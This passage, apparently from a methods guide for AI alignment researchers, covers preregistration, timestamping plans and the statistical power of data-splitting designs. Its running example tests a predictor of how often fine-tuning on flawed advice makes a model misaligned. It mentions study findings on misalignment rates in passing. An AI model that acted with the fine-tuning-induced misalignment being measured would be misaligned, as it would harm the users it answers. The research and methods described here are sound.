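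*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) is closer to the running example. Yuan fine-tuned a small open model to prefer some answers over others, using eight seeds, and measured whether it got worse at three office tasks. Yuan planned to count the model as unharmed only if the confidence intervals for all three changes lay within five percentage points of zero, and specified in advance what to conclude otherwise. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting details from documents, with an interval within the limit. It fell by 3.5 points on writing structured commands, where one interval extended to −5.3, and by 30 points on sorting queries into categories, so Yuan dropped the claim of no harm.

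Yuan had seen two of the eight seeds in pilot runs before finalising the plan. Because the training process was exactly repeatable, running those seeds again added no new evidence. Yuan disclosed this and also analysed the six unseen seeds separately, which gave the same three verdicts. The pilot runs also showed that the scoring program marked "1" as wrong when the expected answer was "Item 1", which had reduced one accuracy score from 98% to 55%. Yuan corrected the scoring rule and locked it before the main runs.

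Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied small language models that learn a grammatical rule early in training and later stop following it. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. They classed a prediction as unscoreable when a measurement failed a check they had specified in advance. For example, they edited the training data to weaken one rule, and did not score a prediction if the edit also damaged unrelated abilities. One prediction excluded in this way would otherwise have counted as a success. They also trained models with three more seeds and have left them unevaluated, as a held-out panel for a later replication.

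Marchenko and Somov had worked extensively with these measurements before writing their predictions, yet most of the predictions did not fully hold. A researcher who feels sure that a predictor will work on new models should therefore probably be less sure. The share of predictions that held does not measure a paper's quality, because researchers choose how risky their predictions are, and predictions in one paper often depend on the same data. Published plans also let readers separate planned results from selected ones. For example, Betley and colleagues found a much lower misalignment rate on their preregistered questions than on the eight questions they had selected.

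### What a time stamp proves

All three papers rely on plans that the researchers kept in their own repositories. Git, the usual software for this, records a date with every saved version of a file. But the date comes from the researcher's own computer, which can be set to any day, and a researcher can rewrite the history before publishing it. Yuan's plan is dated June 2026, but the repository first became public in October, and Yuan acknowledges that the dates are "not independently timestamped".

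A self-kept record is still useful. Readers can compare the plan with the paper, and a researcher who has written down a precise criterion can't change it without noticing. But only readers who trust the researcher's dates can be sure that the plan came before the results.

OSF and AsPredicted, two free registration services, put their own time stamp on each plan. The time stamp proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that nobody had already seen the outcomes or that the researcher registered only one plan. Both services let researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it, so someone could register ten plans for ten predictors, test each on its own new panel, and release only a plan that succeeded.

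Publishing the plan as soon as it is registered solves the second problem. The best solution to the first is to test the predictor on models that did not exist when the researcher registered the plan, such as open models that other developers release later. A researcher who trains all the models can publish the training logs, though readers must trust those too.

### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists adopted preregistration after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro describes a 2015 project in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated a large set of published experiments. It found significant results in 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the original studies, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

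Later comparisons give mixed evidence on whether preregistration helps. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median effect, expressed as a correlation, of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but the comparison did not find smaller effects or fewer positive results among them. Vaccaro nevertheless cites all three papers as early signs of success.

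This evidence is mostly observational, because researchers chose whether to register. Those who register may be more careful or may study smaller effects, and many of the registered reports were replications, which often fail. The contrast is strongest for registered reports, which would make sense if publication bias causes much of the problem, since an ordinary preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish a negative result.

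Researchers also depart from their plans. In 2023, van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 psychology preregistrations with the resulting papers and found that about half of the studies had left out at least one registered hypothesis. Søgaard and colleagues cite further evidence that plans often leave much room for p-hacking. A vague plan that nobody checks probably does little, so a useful plan has to be specific enough for a stranger to carry out and short enough for a reviewer to compare with the paper.

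### A plan for the twelve-model example

The plan below is for testing the surprise score on twelve new models. It fixes the choices that changed the result in earlier sections, such as how to treat scores of exactly 30 and incoherent models. It also fixes the predicted direction, so the test can be one-sided.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| History | We found the surprise score on an earlier panel of twelve models, after six other predictors had failed. Those models play no part in this test. |
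| Hypothesis | Among copies of one base model fine-tuned on flawed advice, datasets with higher surprise scores produce higher misalignment rates. |
| Units | Twelve new datasets, with one training run each. None is a rewritten version of another or of an earlier dataset. |
| Training | Same base model and settings as before (file attached). Seed 101 for every run. We evaluate only the last checkpoint. |
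| Predictor | The base model's average log-probability per token for the good answers minus that for the bad answers. We attach the code and all twelve scores. |
| Outcome | Share of 1,000 answers that the judge scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A score of exactly 30 is not misaligned. Refusals stay in the total. We attach the questions, the judge's instructions and its exact version. |
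| Exclusions | We repeat a crashed run once, with seed 102. We exclude a model if fewer than half of its answers score above 50 for coherence. If we lose more than two models, the test has no verdict. |
| Test | One-sided permutation test of the ordinary correlation, with 100,000 shuffles. The score passes if p is at or below 0.05, which takes a correlation of about 0.50 with twelve models. |
| If it passes | We claim that the score predicts misalignment for this base model and this kind of data. We make no claim about other base models. |
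| If it fails | We report the failure and do not test a revised score on these models. A true correlation of 0.5 would fail about half the time, so we do not conclude that the score is useless. |
| Secondary analyses | Rank correlation, counting scores of 30 as misaligned, including any excluded models, and a second judge. We report all four, and none can change the verdict. |
| Other analyses | We label anything not listed here as exploratory and report every departure from this plan. |
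| Record | We publish this plan in a public registry before the first training run, and we will publish the result either way. No one has trained or evaluated a model on these datasets. |

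## Dividing twenty training runs among the remedies

The plan above uses twelve new runs to test one predictor. A researcher with only twenty runs in total has to decide how many to use for finding a predictor and how many for testing it.

Suppose the twenty runs are independent copies of one base model, each trained on a different dataset, and the researcher has twenty candidate predictors. One has a true correlation of 0.7 with the misalignment rate. The other nineteen are useless and unrelated to one another. The researcher could choose one of three designs:

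- Design A tests a fixed list of all twenty predictors on all twenty runs, with a Bonferroni correction.
- Design B searches on twelve runs and tests only the winner on the other eight.
- Design C searches on all twenty runs and reports the winner without correction.

### The power of each design

The Fisher transformation, used earlier for confidence intervals, converts a true correlation of 0.7 to a z of 0.867. With n runs, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), so the real predictor's z is on average 0.867 × √(n − 3) standard errors from zero.

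In Design A, that distance is 0.867 × √17, or 3.58 standard errors. The corrected threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 requires 3.02 standard errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. The power is 71%, the share of panels in which the measured value exceeds 3.02.

Design B has to succeed twice. On the twelve search runs, the real predictor averages 0.867 × √9, or 2.60 standard errors, while the strongest of the nineteen useless ones typically reaches about 2.1. The probability that the real predictor wins is

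∫ φ(t − 2.60) × [2Φ(t) − 1]^19 dt, for t from 0 to infinity.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(t) is the share of the curve below t. The first factor describes how likely the real predictor is to score t, and the second is the chance that all nineteen useless predictors score between −t and t. The integral comes to 0.66.

On the eight test runs, the real predictor averages 0.867 × √5, or 1.94 standard errors. The search has already fixed the direction, so the researcher can use a one-sided test, which requires 1.64. The real predictor passes 62% of the time, so the overall power is 0.66 × 0.62, or 41%. With a two-sided test, it would be 0.66 × 0.49, or 33%. The approximation is rough for eight runs and understates both figures by a few points, which is much less than the gap to Design A.

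Design C has the 64% false-positive rate calculated earlier for twenty tests when every predictor is useless, but it reports a real predictor more often than the other designs do.

| Design | Reports the real predictor | Reports a useless one although one is real | Reports a useless one when all are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed list, corrected | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| B: search on 12, test on 8 | 41% | 2% | 5% |
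| C: search on 20, no correction | 89% | 9% | 64% |

With a fixed list, correction therefore makes better use of scarce runs than splitting. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) explains that splitting reduces power twice, because the search uses only part of the data and the test uses only the rest. In small panels, splitting reduces power further because the formula for the standard error subtracts three runs from each part, or six in total instead of three. Without that extra loss, Design B would have a power of about 52%.

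Dividing the runs differently barely helps. Searching on eleven and testing on nine gives 42%, and testing the best two predictors on eight runs, each at the 0.025 level, gives 39%. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (Yin and Small, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the best split and notes that power usually changes little near its maximum.

Design B does give an estimate not inflated by the search, provided the researcher reports it whether or not the predictor passes. A Bonferroni correction doesn't guarantee this. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated several candidates, only one of which had a real effect, and calculated Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for whichever scored highest. The intervals contained that candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the top scorer had no real effect. With eight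 runs, however, even an uninflated estimate is imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.94.

### Changing the assumptions

Design A stays ahead whatever the strength of the real predictor.

| True correlation | Power of Design A | Power of Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 67% |
| 0.9 | Over 99% | 93% |

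The number of predictors doesn't change the ranking either. At a true correlation of 0.7, Design A has 84% power with five predictors and Design B has 52%. With 100 predictors the figures are 54% and 28%, and with 1,000 they are 32% and 13%. A longer list raises Design A's threshold, but it also makes Design B more likely to select the wrong predictor. If the predictors resemble one another, a shuffled-outcome test gives Design A a more lenient threshold than the Bonferroni correction does.

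A researcher who strongly favours one predictor can do better than either design by testing only that predictor on all twenty runs. The test has 95% power if the predictor is the real one. It beats Design A if the researcher has more than a 75% chance of naming the real predictor beforehand.

Dependence between runs reduces the power of both designs. Suppose the twenty datasets are ten pairs of near-copies, and the two members of each pair have the same predictor values and outcomes that correlate at 0.5. By Kish's formula, the twenty runs then carry about as much information as thirteen independent ones. If the researcher accounts for the pairs and keeps each pair on one side of the split, Design A's power falls to about 41% and Design B's to about 16%.

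If the researcher overlooks the pairs, Design A becomes riskier than Design B. When every predictor is useless, Design A's false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 31%, while Design B's rises to about 13%. The gap arises because Design A puts twenty predictors through a test that is too lenient, while Design B puts only one through it.

### Published comparisons

David Cox analysed almost the same problem in 1975, and *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) restates his analysis. One of several groups has a positive average and the rest have an average of zero. The researcher either picks the highest group on part of the data and tests it on the rest, or tests the highest group on all the data with a correction for the search. With ten groups, a fairly strong effect and a threshold of 0.01, splitting finds the right group 64% of the time when the search uses 40% of the data,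 while the corrected test finds it 82% of the time. The corrected test has more power in every case Cox tabulated.

Cox still considered splitting fairly efficient for a method that allows flexible analysis. A more serious objection was that two people who split the same data at random can get different answers. There are 125,970 ways to choose twelve runs out of twenty, so a researcher using Design B should fix the split before measuring any outcomes.

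Later theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) finds that splitting the data does no better than an ordinary Bonferroni correction. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (Goeman and Solari, 2022) proves more generally that, for any method that selects hypotheses and then tests them, there is a method that tests the full set directly and makes at least the same discoveries, with the same limit on errors.

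Geneticists work in two stages because measuring every gene variant in every person is expensive. But Pan, Li and colleagues (2011) note in *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies* that analysing the stages separately is often less efficient than a joint test. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* considers one such joint test, which keeps the first-stage data in the final analysis but corrects for all 3,205 original genes. Applied to the twenty runs, this test would be very close to Design A.

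Splitting wins in one published comparison. Small (2024), in *Protocols for Observational Studies*, simulated 500 matched pairs of people with 100 outcomes, only one of which the treatment affected. In a randomised trial, Bonferroni always beat splitting. But splitting was best at every effect size when Small required the result to hold up even if hidden differences within a pair had tripled one person's odds of receiving the treatment.

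Small gives two reasons. More data does little to rule out hidden bias, so setting aside a third of the pairs for the search lost little power. Allowing for the bias also made most useless outcomes very unlikely to pass, so the Bonferroni correction was adjusting for tests that had almost no risk of producing false positives.

Neither reason applies well to twenty training runs. With 500 pairs, a third of the data was enough to identify the right outcome almost every time, whereas a search on twelve runs finds the right predictor only two times in three. The requirement also concerns causes, so it would matter to a researcher who claims that surprising data cause misalignment, since surprising datasets may differ from others in many ways. For a claim that the surprise score predicts misalignment, the comparison with the randomised trial is more relevant.

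*Data carving* is a compromise that reuses the information left over from the search. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) gives a simple example in which splitting produces confidence intervals up to about 41% longer than necessary. But carving requires a selection rule that the researcher can describe mathematically, so it can't be used when the researcher reads the datasets and comes up with an idea.

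### When the right predictor is not on the list

The calculation so far assumes that the researcher has already thought of the real predictor. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017) drop that assumption in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*. They compare a plan that lists ten out of 100 possible hypotheses with a split that lets researchers explore all 100 on half the data. Only one hypothesis is true, and the plan includes it with probability ψ, so the plan's power is ψ times the power of the corrected test.

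For a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, splitting the sample does better above about 2,300 observations if ψ is 0.75, and above about 700 if ψ is 0.25. Fafchamps and Labonne advise against splitting when treatments are very costly and samples are therefore small. Fine-tuning runs are also very costly, so samples of them are small.

By the same reasoning, Design A's power with twenty runs becomes ψ × 71%, which falls below Design B's 41% when ψ is less than about 0.57. Splitting is therefore better if the researcher has little confidence in the list and expects to find the right predictor by exploring. But exploring also turns up more useless predictors. If the search effectively compares 100 candidates instead of twenty, Design B's power drops to 28%, and splitting is better only when ψ is below about 0.39.

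Small describes a case where exploration was clearly worthwhile. Nine of Philadelphia's 19 hospitals closed their obstetric units between 1997 and 2003, and Small's team studied the effect on mothers and babies. They explored 10% of 132,786 matched pairs of births, which gave them more than 13,000 pairs. They had expected to focus on caesarean sections and various birth injuries, but the exploratory data pointed to skeletal injuries during the closures of 1997 to 1999. In the remaining 90%, the closures raised the odds of such injuries by a factor of 1.67, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁸.

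If the list of predictors keeps growing, the researcher can't extend Design A just by counting the predictors tried. Goeman and Solari's result still holds, but the full set now includes every predictor the researcher would have invented if the outcomes had been different. Nobody knows how large that set is, so the researcher can't calculate the threshold and needs fresh runs or hidden outcomes instead.

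A researcher who can think of predictors without seeing the results makes better use of the twenty runs by keeping the outcomes hidden. The researcher can then apply the pass-or-fail rule to all twenty runs, testing up to twenty predictors at a threshold of 0.0025 each, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%. The power is between 68% and 71%, because a useless predictor occasionally passes first and ends the search. But the researcher can't look at which models misbehaved, so new ideas have to come from theory, the training data or earlier panels.

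### Spending every run on exploration

Design C is the best of the three at finding the real predictor. The real predictor comes first in about 90% of searches on all twenty runs, but in only 66% of searches on the twelve that remain when eight are reserved for a test. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey's defence of exploration, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" A predictor has to be found before anyone can test it, and a project may reasonably leave the test to somebody else.

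The case for exploration is stronger when the effect is weaker. At a true correlation of 0.5, Design A misses the real predictor nearly four times in five, and Design B misses it nearly nine times in ten. A search of all twenty runs would rank the same predictor first about 55% of the time. A project that required a confirmed result would probably have nothing to report, while an exploratory project would often identify the right predictor for the next project to test.

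Such a lead is still far from a finding. Suppose half of all projects list one real predictor, with a correlation of 0.7, and the other half list none. About 55% of the significant winners from Design C would be real, compared with about 88% of the predictors that pass in Design A. If a lead from Design C then passed a one-sided test on twelve fresh runs, the probability that it was real would rise to about 95%.

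Using all twenty runs for exploration is the right choice if the researcher has no list of predictors worth testing, a false lead would waste only a few runs, and someone is likely to test the lead on new models. It is the wrong choice if a company will use the predictor to decide which datasets are safe, or if nobody plans to train new models. The paper should describe the lead precisely, for example as "the best of twenty predictors on twenty runs, not yet tested on new ones", and publish the results for the other nineteen predictors.

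### An order of steps by cost

A small project can start with the steps that need only time and leave new training until last.

1. Keep a log of every predictor tried, including those that an AI agent tried. Each entry takes a minute and records the idea, the exact calculation, the result, and whether anyone had already seen the outcomes. Fafchamps and Labonne point out that a Bonferroni correction works only if the researcher can keep track of every test. Someone who tries twenty useless predictors but remembers and corrects for seven has a 13% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.
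2. Write the list before measuring any outcomes, and shorten it. Cutting twenty predictors to five raises Design A's power from 71% to 84%, as long as the real one stays on the list.
3. Register the list, the outcome measure and the test publicly before the first training run. This may take an afternoon.
4. Write a script that hides the outcomes, if the list is likely to grow. The researcher has to do this before anyone looks at the results.
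5. Run a shuffled-outcome test on the whole list, and report the alternative ways of scoring the answers. With saved scores, this takes seconds or minutes of computing. If the log contains predictors that someone designed after seeing the outcomes, those need steps 7 and 8.
6. Score the saved answers with a second judge and compute any null baselines. These checks need some computing but no training.
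7. Test the best predictor on public models or published results that nobody on the project has examined. The researcher may have to sample new answers but doesn't have to train anything.
8. Train new models on new datasets, and use them to test one predictor in a direction stated beforehand. Twelve runs give about 83% power if the true correlation is 0.7, but only about 50% if it is 0.5.
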